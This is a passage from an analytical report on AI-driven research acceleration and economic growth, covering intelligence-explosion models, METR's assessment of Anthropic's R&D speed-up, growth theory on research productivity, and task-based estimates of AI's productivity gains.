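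A harder problem for the optimists is that discoveries made on small models may not work on large ones. Josephson considers this a key point in the debate in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older models with and without particular innovations. The researchers accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, of which a factor of about 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale and a factor of only about 2.6 from changes whose benefit doesn't. If future improvements are similar, AI researchers may not be able to find them with small experiments, and the gains will shrink if training runs stop getting bigger.

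A shortage of computing power would therefore almost certainly slow the loop, but nobody knows whether the loop would stop. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets, which would test this far better than old company data can.

### More AI researchers or better ones

Standard growth models imply that enough first-year computer science students could match the research of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible and so splits AI progress into two parts. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much it gets done on those tasks per unit of computing.

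A runaway needs both efficiency and capability to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its tasks almost instantly, but progress still depends on how fast people do the rest. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks without supplying any more AI labour.

Tadepalli estimates capability using METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. He estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the research work that only people could do before. That gives a return of 3.45, well above the 1 needed for a runaway. The return for efficiency is only 1.07, meaning that each doubling of total research input has made AI about 2.1 times as efficient. A runaway requires at least a factor of 2.

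Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges. Both conditions held in 49 percent of them, though he warns that this is not the probability of a runaway. The result depends mostly on how quickly efficiency is improving. A runaway occurred in none of the fifth of simulations where efficiency improved most slowly, compared with 85 percent of the fifth where it improved fastest.

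His model leaves out the computing needed for experiments, which makes a runaway look easier than it would be. It also leaves out the possibility that AI becomes much better than people at choosing what to research, which could make a runaway easier. Tadepalli's best estimate is just above the threshold and Cunningham and colleagues' is below it, but the inputs are so uncertain that the two papers hardly disagree.

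### How fast a runaway could get

Progress would still take time after AI passed the threshold. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that a developer has to design and train each model before it can help build the next one. He calls the length of this cycle the generation time.

In a simple example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI takes over the work of making computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years, the second takes one year because the AI thinks twice as fast, and the third takes six months. The total never exceeds four years, so in this model speed becomes infinite by then. If every doubling took at least a month, growth could still be extremely fast, but speed could never become infinite by a fixed date.

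Ord thinks there is very likely a minimum time for each round of improvement. AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but that contributes only a small part of progress. Training a better model from scratch takes months, and a new generation of chipmaking machines can take decades. He expects any explosion to speed up from a human pace to a machine pace, stay there for a while and then level off. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mainly by Google DeepMind researchers, also expects obstacles to slow such growth eventually, but says nobody knows when.

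A burst could also end early because AI speeds up only some of the work. If two stages of training use equal amounts of computing, and AI cuts the computing needed for one of them to almost nothing, overall efficiency only doubles. Cunningham and colleagues call such short-lived bursts growth spurts.

### What Anthropic and METR have measured

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. As Tadepalli explains, the company divided this work into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each. It used its own models to make the ratings, and did not publish the individual ratings or the list of tasks.

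The index measures who leads the work, not how fast it goes. By Amdahl's law, if 26 percent of the work took no time, the whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. People still supervise the tasks that Claude leads, which lowers the gain, but Claude also speeds up tasks that people lead.

In its public risk report that August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but said the models of mid-July might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

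On 5 November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 people. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible and attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty.

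The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that other reasonable analyses of the data give between 1.1 and 2.9 times, and that including every developer's models gives 1.4. The index also favours tasks that are easy to check, and progress may have been unusually slow in the comparison period. Outsiders can't examine these problems properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

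The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had said of an earlier model a few months before. Such a doubling would exceed the 15 percent threshold if the newer model scored less than about five points higher than the earlier one. But METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and a speedup for one person is not the same as a speedup for the whole company.

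METR's twofold figure does not show that the acceleration can sustain itself. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training didn't cause the acceleration, but computing power was still growing. A self-sustaining acceleration would have to continue even if outside inputs stopped growing, and nobody has tested that.

AI also still struggles with research that has no obvious score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished conference papers, whose answers the agents could not have seen. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the two results and rejected both. Two papers are too few to establish a failure rate, and developers have since released stronger models, but the test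 covers the kind of work the index tends to miss.

### Would rivals speed up too?

If Anthropic's pace has doubled, a four-month lead over a rival is now as large a gap in capability as an eight-month lead was before. Anthropic also had not released its most capable models at the time of METR's assessment. It finished training three of them between July and October, so it could use them for research before anyone else could rent or study them.

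To pull away, though, a developer has to stop others from making the same gains. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions partly by saying that the details could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. His statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), implies that rivals could copy at least part of the speed-up if they knew how it worked. Anthropic can hide a method for a while, but rivals with similar models may discover it themselves.

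METR assessed only Anthropic, so its report can't show whether the company is gaining on its competitors. The lower figure for all developers might suggest that it is, but METR offers other explanations, such as Anthropic tuning its models less closely to benchmarks. There is much stronger evidence that AI research has sped up at one leading company, and perhaps at several, than that one company is leaving the others behind.

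### Faster AI research without faster everything else

Even a developer that pulled away might lead in only some kinds of work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise the output of the wider economy. The loop in which AI speeds up its own development requires only narrow capabilities. An AI could become very good at making training cheaper, writing code and proving theorems while improving slowly at running a clinical trial or managing a building site.

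In their model, faster progress in algorithms speeds up broad capabilities only if each improvement in algorithms keeps raising those capabilities by as much as the last. That could fail if, for example, broad skills depend on data that developers don't have. Much of the recent progress in AI comes from training on tasks that a computer can grade, and few such tasks would teach a model to calm an anxious patient or settle a dispute between contractors.

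Benchmarks can hide what a model still can't do. Ord notes that METR's time horizon could in principle become infinite if a model completed every task of the tested kind without error. The same model might still be unable to keep learning on the job or come up with original ideas, in which case many industries would remain almost unchanged.

Developers who make only narrow progress might also run short of money. They buy chips with revenue and with money from investors, who expect revenue later. If better algorithms don't make AI more useful to customers, both sources could disappear, which would worsen the shortage of computing power.

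However, narrow progress may also lead to broad progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI trying only to raise benchmark scores might discover a way for models to learn from very few examples while they work. Such a model could pick up skills in a hospital or a factory that it couldn't learn from any existing training data.

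## If research sped up, how much faster would the economy grow?

Suppose AI multiplied research effort not just in AI but in medicine, energy, farming and every other field. Growth would rise less than proportionally, because the easiest discoveries tend to come first and each further gain takes more work. Economists have a standard model for weighing extra research against this growing difficulty, and much of the disagreement about AI and growth is over which numbers to put into it.

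### How ideas accumulate

In semi-endogenous growth models, productivity depends on a stock of ideas, A, which economists usually measure by TFP. Researchers add to it at this rate:

growth of ideas = v × R^λ × A^(φ − 1)

R is research input, and v is a constant that covers anything else that makes research productive. The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much more research input speeds up progress at any given moment. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. A common assumption is 0.75, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. Doubling their number then makes progress 2^0.75, or about 1.68, times as fast.

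The exponent φ (phi) determines how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. If φ is 1, as in Paul Romer's 1990 model, the last term disappears, and a fixed number of researchers can raise productivity by the same percentage every year forever. If φ is below 1, each further percentage gain takes more research than the last.

Growth can then stay steady only if research input keeps growing. In the long run:

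growth of ideas = λ / (1 − φ) × growth of research input

The fraction λ / (1 − φ) is the long-run elasticity of the stock of ideas with respect to research input. If it is 0.35, a permanent 1 percent increase in research input eventually makes the stock of ideas about 0.35 percent larger.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues tested whether constant research effort produces constant growth. They defined research productivity as productivity growth divided by the effective number of researchers, which they calculated from research spending and the wages of highly educated workers.

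The 2017 version of "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates that American research effort had grown 23-fold since the 1930s, while growth in total factor productivity (TFP) had fallen by a little less than half. Each unit of research therefore contributed about 41 times less to growth. At that rate of decline, the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth steady.

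The table shows what they found in particular fields. The last column gives β, the percentage by which research productivity falls for each 1 percent of progress, so a higher β means ideas get harder to find more quickly. If λ is 1, β equals 1 − φ.

| Field | Yearly fall in research productivity | Years to halve | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy | 5.3 percent | 13 | 3.4 |
| Density of computer chips | 6.8 percent | 10 | 0.2 |
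| Corn yields | 6.2 to 9.9 percent | 7 to 11 | 4.5 to 7.2 |
| Soybean yields | 4.4 to 7.3 percent | 9 to 16 | 3.8 to 6.3 |
| Wheat yields | 3.3 to 6.1 percent | 11 to 21 | 3.7 to 6.8 |
| New drugs | 3.5 percent | 20 | Not comparable |
| Cancer, by clinical trials | 5.7 percent | 12 | Not comparable |
| Heart disease, by clinical trials | 7.2 percent | 10 | Not comparable |
| Sales of individual firms | 11.1 percent | 6 | 1.1 |

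Chips have the lowest β, even though doubling their density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Density grew by about 35 percent a year while research productivity fell by 7 percent a year, which gives a β of 7 / 35 = 0.2. Ideas about chips therefore got harder to find quite slowly relative to the progress made. Research productivity fell fast because the industry was progressing so fast, with research effort growing more quickly than anywhere else. If AI raised the growth of chip research by one percentage point, density would eventually grow 5 points faster, whereas the same increase in corn research would add about 0.2 points.

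Some of these results depend on what counts as research. For the health figures, according to the OECD, Bloom and colleagues compared years of life saved with the number of scientific articles or clinical trials. Cancer research productivity fell by 5.7 percent a year when measured by trials, but by only 0.6 percent when measured by articles. For cotton, research productivity rose on one of the two measures. Research productivity in drugs has also partly recovered. According to an online appendix from 2019, it fell by a factor of 11 between 1970 and 2007, but by a factor of only five between 1970 and 2014.

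In *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find*, the agricultural economists Alston and Pardey (2022) object that these figures measure exponential growth rather than ideas. If plant breeders add two bushels an acre every year, the percentage gain shrinks even though they are as inventive as ever. Bloom and colleagues accept that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title for their paper. But percentages are the relevant measure for a claim about doubling growth rates.

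A β of 3.4 for the whole economy gives a long-run elasticity of 0.29 (1 / 3.4). Other ways of adjusting research spending for wages, reported in the 2019 appendix, give a β of 2.5 or 2.6 and an elasticity of about 0.4. An elasticity of 0.35 is a reasonable middle value.

### What extra research buys

With an elasticity of 0.35, research input must grow by about 2.9 percent a year (1 / 0.35) for ideas to grow by 1 percent a year, and by about 5.7 percent for ideas to grow by 2 percent. At the faster rate, research input would double every 12 or 13 years instead of about every 24.

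Output per person eventually grows faster than the stock of ideas, because firms buy more equipment as they become more productive. If capital earns a third of income, output per person grows about 1.5 times as fast as TFP. Doubling the growth rate of output per person still requires doubling the growth rate of ideas, which requires doubling the growth rate of research.

A one-off increase in research does much less. If research input doubled once and then grew at its usual rate, the stock of ideas would end up 27 percent larger than otherwise (2^0.35 ≈ 1.27). A thousandfold increase would make it about 11 times as large. In both cases growth would eventually return to its old rate, though this could take decades. The table assumes that ideas were growing by 1 percent a year before the increase and that λ is 0.75.

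| Years after the increase | Idea growth, research doubled | Stock of ideas, research doubled | Idea growth, research up 1,000-fold | Stock of ideas, research up 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 percent | 1 percent larger | 37 percent | 2.1 times as large |
| 10 | 1.5 percent | 6 percent larger | 5.1 percent | 5.3 times as large |
| 30 | 1.3 percent | 14 percent larger | 2.1 percent | 7.9 times as large |
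| 100 | 1.05 percent | 25 percent larger | 1.1 percent | 10.6 times as large |

Doubling research would therefore not double economic growth, even for a year. A thousandfold increase would more than double it for about 30 years, which is temporary but long enough to count as doubled growth by any practical test.

People alone could not keep research growing at 5.7 percent a year forever, because a country eventually runs out of people to turn into researchers. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) reaches this conclusion in a model with saving and capital. In the long run, population growth determines the growth rate, while saving and the share of effort that goes into research mainly determine how rich the economy is. Growth in this model swings up and down instead of settling if existing knowledge hinders new discoveries strongly enough.

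AI could break this link with population, because a developer can add AI researchers by adding chips. Genewein and colleagues think the growing difficulty of research might then slow progress only slightly. They also say it is unclear whether this difficulty is already slowing AI research.

### A century of progress in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect AI to increase research a thousandfold and far more. They estimate that running a model of a given ability becomes about ten times cheaper every year, and that the computing power available to run models grows 2.5-fold. Together, these trends would multiply the number of equally capable AI researchers by 25 each year, while the number of human researchers grows by about 4 percent. If AI did 1 percent as much research as people in one year, it would do 25 percent as much the next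 year and about six times as much the year after.

The tenfold figure is based partly on falling AI prices. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (pieces of text) in late 2022, and less than three years later a model with a better score on a broad knowledge test cost about $0.04. A model that matches another on such a test may not match it at research, so the number of useful AI researchers could grow more slowly. But the 25-fold figure leaves out gains from making each AI researcher smarter.

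MacAskill and Moorhouse then calculate how much research it would take to fit a century of technological progress into a decade. They set λ at 0.75 and 1 − φ at 2.4, which gives a long-run elasticity of 0.31. An immediate 21.5-fold increase in research would make progress ten times as fast. But ideas would then get harder to find ten times as fast, so research input would have to keep growing by 40 percent a year. Together, the initial jump and ten years of growth would increase research input about 600-fold (21.5 × 1.4¹⁰ ≈ 620).

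In their conservative scenario, AI has matched human researchers, but developers can't make training runs any larger and AI doesn't speed up its own development. Research effort still rises ten-million-fold over the next decade. (One sentence in the paper gives ten billion, but the table and the calculation use ten million.) In their model, TFP would end up about 50 times as high, equivalent to more than 300 years of progress at the usual rate.

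### When AI multiplies only the thinking

Critics reply that research also needs experiments, equipment and time. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* looks at chips, robotics and medicine, and concludes that the number of experiments researchers can run is most likely to limit progress. It quotes a researcher on Google's Gemini team who guessed that the programme would go perhaps five times as fast with ten times the computing power. Taken literally, that guess implies an elasticity of 0.7 for computing alone, so extra thinkers would add little. But this is one person's guess about AI research, and other fields may differ.

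MacAskill and Moorhouse try to allow for these physical limits. Labour accounts for about 70 percent of American R&D spending, so they give thinking a weight of 0.7 and physical inputs a weight of 0.3. If the physical inputs don't grow, making progress ten times as fast at the outset takes 3.7 times as much thinking as it would without these limits. To be safe, they allow for ten times as much, which raises the total required from about 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold, still far below ten million-fold.

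But their formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of one, so enough thinking can make up for any shortage of laboratories. If the elasticity were 0.5, even unlimited thinking could raise research input only 3.3-fold (1 / 0.3). The table shows how this limits the effect of a thousandfold increase in thinking, with the same starting point as before and physical inputs on their normal path.

| How easily thinking replaces physical inputs | Increase in research input | Stock of ideas in the end | Average idea growth in the first ten years |
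|---|---|---|---|
| Research is all thinking | 1,000-fold | 11 times as large | 19 percent a year |
| Elasticity of one | 126-fold | 5.4 times as large | 11 percent a year |
| Elasticity of 0.5 | 3.3-fold | 1.5 times as large | 2.2 percent a year |

The two sides can agree about how quickly ideas get harder to find and still expect very different growth. They disagree most about how far thinking can replace experiments. Even the pessimistic case roughly doubles idea growth for ten years, but only because the calculation assumes that AI transforms research in every field at once and that firms use the results immediately. If the same 50 percent gain took 50 years to arrive, it would add less than one percentage point a year.

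MacAskill and Moorhouse reply to the critics that simulations could replace many experiments, that AI researchers could plan the remaining ones much better, and that people could move into laboratory work under AI direction until robots took over. They add that average progress could be very fast even if medicine stood still, as long as mathematics, computer science and computational biology advanced enough.

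That last reply is less convincing for economic growth than for knowledge. A burst of new theorems may count as a century of mathematics and add almost nothing to output. MacAskill and Moorhouse also acknowledge that an industry can shrink as a share of the economy as it improves, as farming has. They think a century of technological progress in a decade is more likely than not, but that is not a forecast of a century's economic growth in a decade.

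The calculation has another weakness, which Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford University, pointed out to Epoch AI. In the standard model, a large enough research effort can make progress as fast as you like. Trammell said this can't be right, because there is a limit to how much engineers can improve an assembly line in five minutes, however many of them work on it.

One alternative makes growth depend on the logarithm of research effort, so each tenfold increase in effort adds the same amount to growth. If productivity starts out growing by 1.5 percent a year, that amount is about 2.6 percentage points. A ten-million-fold increase in effort then raises growth to 19.6 percent a year, still a little more than a tenfold speed-up, but this version leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that when this difficulty is included, the case for a century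 of progress in a decade is no longer clear.

Trammell thinks the standard model could also be too pessimistic. Large research teams work inefficiently partly because people can share only a little of what they know. A single AI with the capacity of many researchers might avoid that problem.

### Research that relies more on machines

AI might also raise growth without replacing researchers. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) studies what happens when research relies more on computing power and less on people. Firms can build more computers whenever it is profitable, but the number of scientists depends largely on population.

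They used data on AI models for recognising images and locating objects in them, published from 2012 to 2021. They compared each model's performance with the computing power used to develop it and with an estimate of its developers' skill, based on their publication records. A 1 percent increase in computing power was associated with 0.15 to 0.18 percent faster progress, and a 1 percent increase in skill with about 0.3 percent faster progress. A firm that divided its budget optimally would therefore spend 29 to 44 percent of it on computing, depending on the task and the method of estimation. In most American science and engineering, equipment and software account for less than 20 percent of the budget.

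In their growth model, this difference feeds on itself. Better technology raises output, some of that output becomes research equipment, and the equipment helps to produce better technology. If k is the elasticity of progress with respect to capital, l the elasticity with respect to labour and n population growth, then in the long run:

growth of ideas = n × (k + l) / (1 − k − φ)

Besiroglu and colleagues set l at 0.4 and φ at 0.5. With population growth of 1 percent, ideas grow by about 1 percent a year if capital accounts for a tenth of research spending, and by about 2.1 percent if it accounts for 34 percent. If all research became as capital-intensive as computer vision, their preferred estimates of growth are 2.1 to 2.4 percent a year. That is 1.7 to 2 times the average growth in American productivity from 1948 to 2021. The faster growth would last, unlike the gain from a one-off increase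 in researchers.

The estimate is sensitive to φ, though. It assumes a value of 0.5, which means that ideas get harder to find much more slowly than Bloom and colleagues estimated. With MacAskill and Moorhouse's value of −1.4, the same shift towards capital would raise growth about 1.5-fold instead of 2.1-fold. Growth in this model also depends on population growth, so if the population grew half as fast, ideas would also grow half as fast.

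Computer vision may be an unusually favourable case as well. Researchers had plenty of labelled images, and Besiroglu and colleagues warn that extra computing may help less where data are scarce or expensive, as with protein structures. They found that computing could replace skill fairly easily, with an elasticity of substitution close to one, but testing an image classifier costs almost nothing compared with testing a battery or a drug. Their result, a doubling of growth, is plausible for research that computers can largely carry out, but much less certain for other research.

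### Would innovation still pay?

All these calculations assume that more research input means more innovation. In his interview with Epoch AI, Trammell objected that the reward for innovating, rather than the number of researchers, may limit growth. A firm develops a new product because a patent or trade secret will give it a temporary monopoly. If better products arrive too quickly, the monopoly ends before the firm has recovered its costs.

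Suppose a product costs $100 million to develop and earns $25 million a year until a better one replaces it, so it pays for itself in four years. If AI helps rivals replace it after three years instead of six, it loses money. But if AI also cuts the development cost to $50 million, the product pays for itself in two years and is still worth developing. Trammell's objection therefore matters most where AI speeds up imitation and replacement more than it cuts costs, for example when a product still needs expensive trials or a new factory.

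Trammell sees signs of the problem among AI developers, who keep paying for better models and then losing customers to the next one. So far this has not stopped them from investing. In the most extreme economic models of this kind, research depends only on spending, so automating researchers changes nothing. Trammell thinks these models go too far and that, if one has to choose, the standard model is closer to the truth.

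Trammell also mentions a claim by the economist James Bessen that new research increasingly takes business from earlier innovations. An online retailer might spend billions on logistics to win customers who would otherwise have paid a penny more elsewhere. The retailer gains a lot, but the economy gains very little. If this is common, the figures on research productivity partly reflect competition for the same customers and overstate how much harder ideas have become to find. But AI that sped up this kind of research wouldn't add much to growth. Trammell isn't sure Bessen is right.

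Bazzichi and colleagues have built a model of how shorter monopolies change the kind of research firms do. In the model, AI at first encourages firms to combine ideas from distant fields, which is risky but can lead to major inventions. Under some conditions, once AI does enough of the work, the threat of quick replacement pushes firms back towards small, safe improvements. Knowledge may still grow faster because innovations come more often, but its growth can also slow if firms become too cautious. The model has not been tested against data on how firms behave. If it is right, a single developer far ahead of everyone else would have one advantage, because it would have less reason to fear that a rival would replace its inventions. That developer would still have to consider whether each new product was worth the sales it took from the last one.

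## How much growth would come from automating ordinary work?

Most people work outside research, in jobs such as bookkeeping, customer service, lorry driving and nursing. AI that made some of this work cheaper would raise output even if it never invented anything. To work out the gain, economists divide the economy into tasks, such as reviewing a contract or taking a patient's history. They then estimate how many tasks AI will do or help with, and how much money it will save on each.

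### Hulten's theorem

In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten showed how to turn savings on single tasks into a gain for the whole economy:

gain in productivity ≈ share of the economy affected × average cost saving

Suppose invoicing makes up 2 percent of the economy's costs, and AI makes it 30 percent cheaper. That frees 0.6 percent of the economy's workers and equipment for other work. If markets work well, they produce about as much value there as they cost, so output rises by about 0.6 percent.

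The rule is exact only for small changes. If invoicing became almost free, firms would not send many more invoices, so invoicing would shrink as a share of spending, and each further saving would add less to output. The rule also assumes that the people who used to do the invoicing soon find other work.

### One formula, two answers

Acemoglu (2025) applied this rule to AI in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* and predicted only a small gain. Aghion and Bunel (2024) put different numbers into the same formula in *AI and Growth* and got a gain ten times as large. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists their inputs side by side.

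| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks exposed to AI | 20 percent | 60 percent | 3.0 |
| Share of those where AI is worth using | 23 percent | 50 percent | 2.2 |
| Average saving on labour | 27 percent | 40 percent | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of costs in those tasks | 53.5 percent | 57 percent | 1.07 |
| Gain in TFP over ten years | 0.7 percent | 6.8 percent | About 10 |

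The first two inputs explain about four fifths of the gap (measured in logarithms, because the inputs multiply). Acemoglu expects AI to do or help with about 5 percent of the economy's tasks within ten years, while Aghion and Bunel expect 30 percent. They disagree much less about how useful AI is once someone uses it.

Acemoglu's 23 percent comes from a study of computer vision, which is AI that interprets images. The study found that at current costs, American firms would save money by using AI in only 23 percent of the tasks where it could replace human vision. Aghion and Bunel object that this assumes the technology will get no cheaper for ten years. If its cost falls by 22 percent a year, as the cost of computing has recently, the share rises to about 50 percent. They are right, especially since the price of running a language model of a given ability has fallen much faster.

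Their own figure of 60 percent for exposed tasks is less secure because it comes from a study of the abilities that jobs require, not the separate tasks within each job. It may therefore include a lot of work that AI can't do. Studies of individual tasks put the share at 18.5 to 20 percent.

Larger savings per task would not close the gap alone. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), an experiment on consulting, data analysis and management tasks, found an efficiency gain about three times the figure Acemoglu used. Tripling his figure would raise his growth estimate to only about 2 percent over ten years. The experiment also linked each year of progress in AI models to an 8 percent fall in task time, so a fixed figure for savings soon becomes outdated.

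Acemoglu thinks even 0.7 percent may be too high, because the early experiments used tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear measure of success. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* reports that he forecasts a productivity gain of roughly 0.05 percent a year and a total rise in GDP of 1.1 to 1.6 percent over ten years. It contrasts this forecast with claims that AI will double growth. The OECD's *Miracle or Myth?* falls between the two estimates, projecting that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points to annual TFP growth.

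### What doubled growth would take

Ten years of growth at 4 percent instead of 2 would leave output about 21 percent higher. Under Hulten's theorem, AI could produce that gain by cutting costs by 42 percent across half of the economy (0.5 × 0.42 = 0.21).

This calculation needs two corrections, which nearly cancel out. First, labour accounts for only about 60 percent of costs, so half of all labour is about 30 percent. If AI saves on nothing else, it would have to make that labour 70 percent cheaper. Second, higher productivity encourages firms to buy more equipment. Once they have done so, output per person rises about 1.7 times as much as TFP (1 / 0.6), so a TFP gain of about 12 percent is enough. Half of all labour would then have to become about 40 percent cheaper.

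Acemoglu's estimate is far below 12 percent, and Aghion and Bunel's central estimate is a little more than half of that. Only the top of their range, 1.24 percentage points a year for ten years, would just about double growth. That requires 68 percent of all tasks to be exposed to AI, and AI to be worth using in 80 percent of those.

Growth is easier to double where it is slow. Aghion and Bunel put France's potential productivity growth at 0.5 percent a year, so even their central estimate of 0.68 extra percentage points would more than double it.

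### Three scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents a fuller model of the American economy that includes investment, unemployment and research. Charles Jones also co-wrote the study of research productivity discussed in the previous section.

The paper divides workers into two groups and assumes that AI affects only the cognitive group's tasks. That group covers management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ 62 percent of workers. The other group includes builders, drivers and cleaners.

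All three scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026, when AI could affect 14 percent of the economy's labour tasks and people used it about 10 percent of the time they did those tasks. AI therefore played a part in roughly 1.4 percent of all work. The table shows each scenario's assumptions for the start of 2030 and their results.

| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
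| **Assumptions** | | | | |
| Share of labour tasks AI can affect | – | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for them | – | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Cost saving each time | – | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Share of AI's work done without a person | – | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per task automated | – | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Results** | | | | |
| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
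| GDP growth over the final year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Average yearly GDP growth, 2024 to 2030 | 2.0% | 2.3% | 3.4% | 6.9% |
| TFP compared with no AI | – | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The six-year averages come from the paper's index of GDP, and the cost savings from its logarithmic figures.

In the final year, growth is 2.7 times its normal rate in the substantial scenario and nearly eight times in the extreme one. But the scenarios hardly differ before 2028. Over all six years, growth in the substantial scenario is only 1.7 times the normal rate, so that scenario would not yet pass the test of five years at double the earlier average. The extreme scenario would pass, on average, in the United States, the only country the model covers. The model divides the economy by occupation rather than by industry, so it can't show whether growth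 doubles in most sectors.

Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a summary for general readers, describes growth in the substantial scenario as twice the normal rate. That is fair for the period as a whole, though it matches neither the average growth rate over the six years nor the rate in the final year.

How plausible the scenarios are depends largely on how fast people adopt AI. The modest scenario requires AI's share of all work to rise from 1.4 to 4 percent in three and a half years. The substantial scenario requires it to reach 12 percent in that time, doubling about every 13 months, and the extreme one requires 30 percent, doubling about every nine and a half months. Aghion and Bunel also assume 30 percent, but over ten years.

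The assumed savings per task are more plausible. For 2026, Korinek and colleagues assume gains in line with trials inside companies, about a quarter of what an analysis of conversations with Claude suggested. In the extreme scenario, the gains rise to half of the Claude-based estimate by 2030.

### Who made the scenarios, and what they leave out

The Anthropic Institute, part of a company that sells AI, published the paper. That is a reason for caution, although Korinek and colleagues state their assumptions and anyone can change them in an online version of the model. The institute had 18 economists, including Acemoglu, comment on a draft without asking them to endorse its conclusions. Some thought the extreme scenario was more of a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already show.

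The paper shows what would have to happen for growth to double, but Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to its three scenarios and do not present them as predictions. In September 2026 they thought none could be ruled out.

They also surveyed 10,980 American adults about what AI will be able to do and how widely people will use it. When they ran the answers through the model, the median result was 5.3 percent growth in 2030, close to the substantial scenario. But respondents did not forecast growth themselves, and the result depends on how the question was worded. Workers in cognitive jobs expected AI to be capable of 71 percent of such work by 2030 based on a list of sample tasks, but 27 percent when asked about their own working hours.

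The largest omission is robotics. In the model, AI never takes over physical work, which is the main reason the scenarios stop at 2030. Capable robots would make it possible for AI to do the other 38 percent of jobs. The model also leaves out recessions, financial crises and the fall in spending that could follow if many people lost their jobs.

Doubled growth could still leave some workers with lower pay. In the extreme scenario, wages in cognitive jobs end up 11.5 percent lower than they would have been without AI, and wages in other jobs 34 percent higher. Labour's share of national income falls from 60 to 45 percent, so workers' total income barely changes and almost all the extra output goes to the owners of capital.

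### Why investment matters so much

In the substantial scenario, TFP rises by 3.1 percent but GDP by 8.3 percent. Hulten's theorem gives almost the same TFP gain (0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 ≈ 0.032, where 0.45 is the cost saving in logarithms). Most of the remaining GDP gain comes from extra capital. Firms need computers and data centres to do the tasks that AI takes over from people, and by 2030 the capital stock is 13.8 percent larger than it would be without AI.

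This also explains why the scenario looks so different from Aghion and Bunel's estimate. MIT Stone Center calculates that TFP grows by an extra 0.51 percentage points a year in the substantial scenario, slightly less than the 0.68 that Aghion and Bunel estimate. Growth more than doubles in the final year because the model adds investment and because much of the gain comes late.

The result therefore depends on how readily investors supply the capital. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3 percent for each 1 percent rise in what it earns. They acknowledge that this is a stronger response than past saving over five-year periods would suggest, but argue that computing capacity attracts money from all over the world and takes only a year or two to build. If the figure were 1 percent instead, GDP would rise by 6.4 percent in the substantial scenario and 21 percent in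 the extreme one.

### Why faster research adds so little

One result surprised Korinek and colleagues. Even in the extreme scenario, faster research makes the stock of ideas only 0.6 percent larger by 2030.

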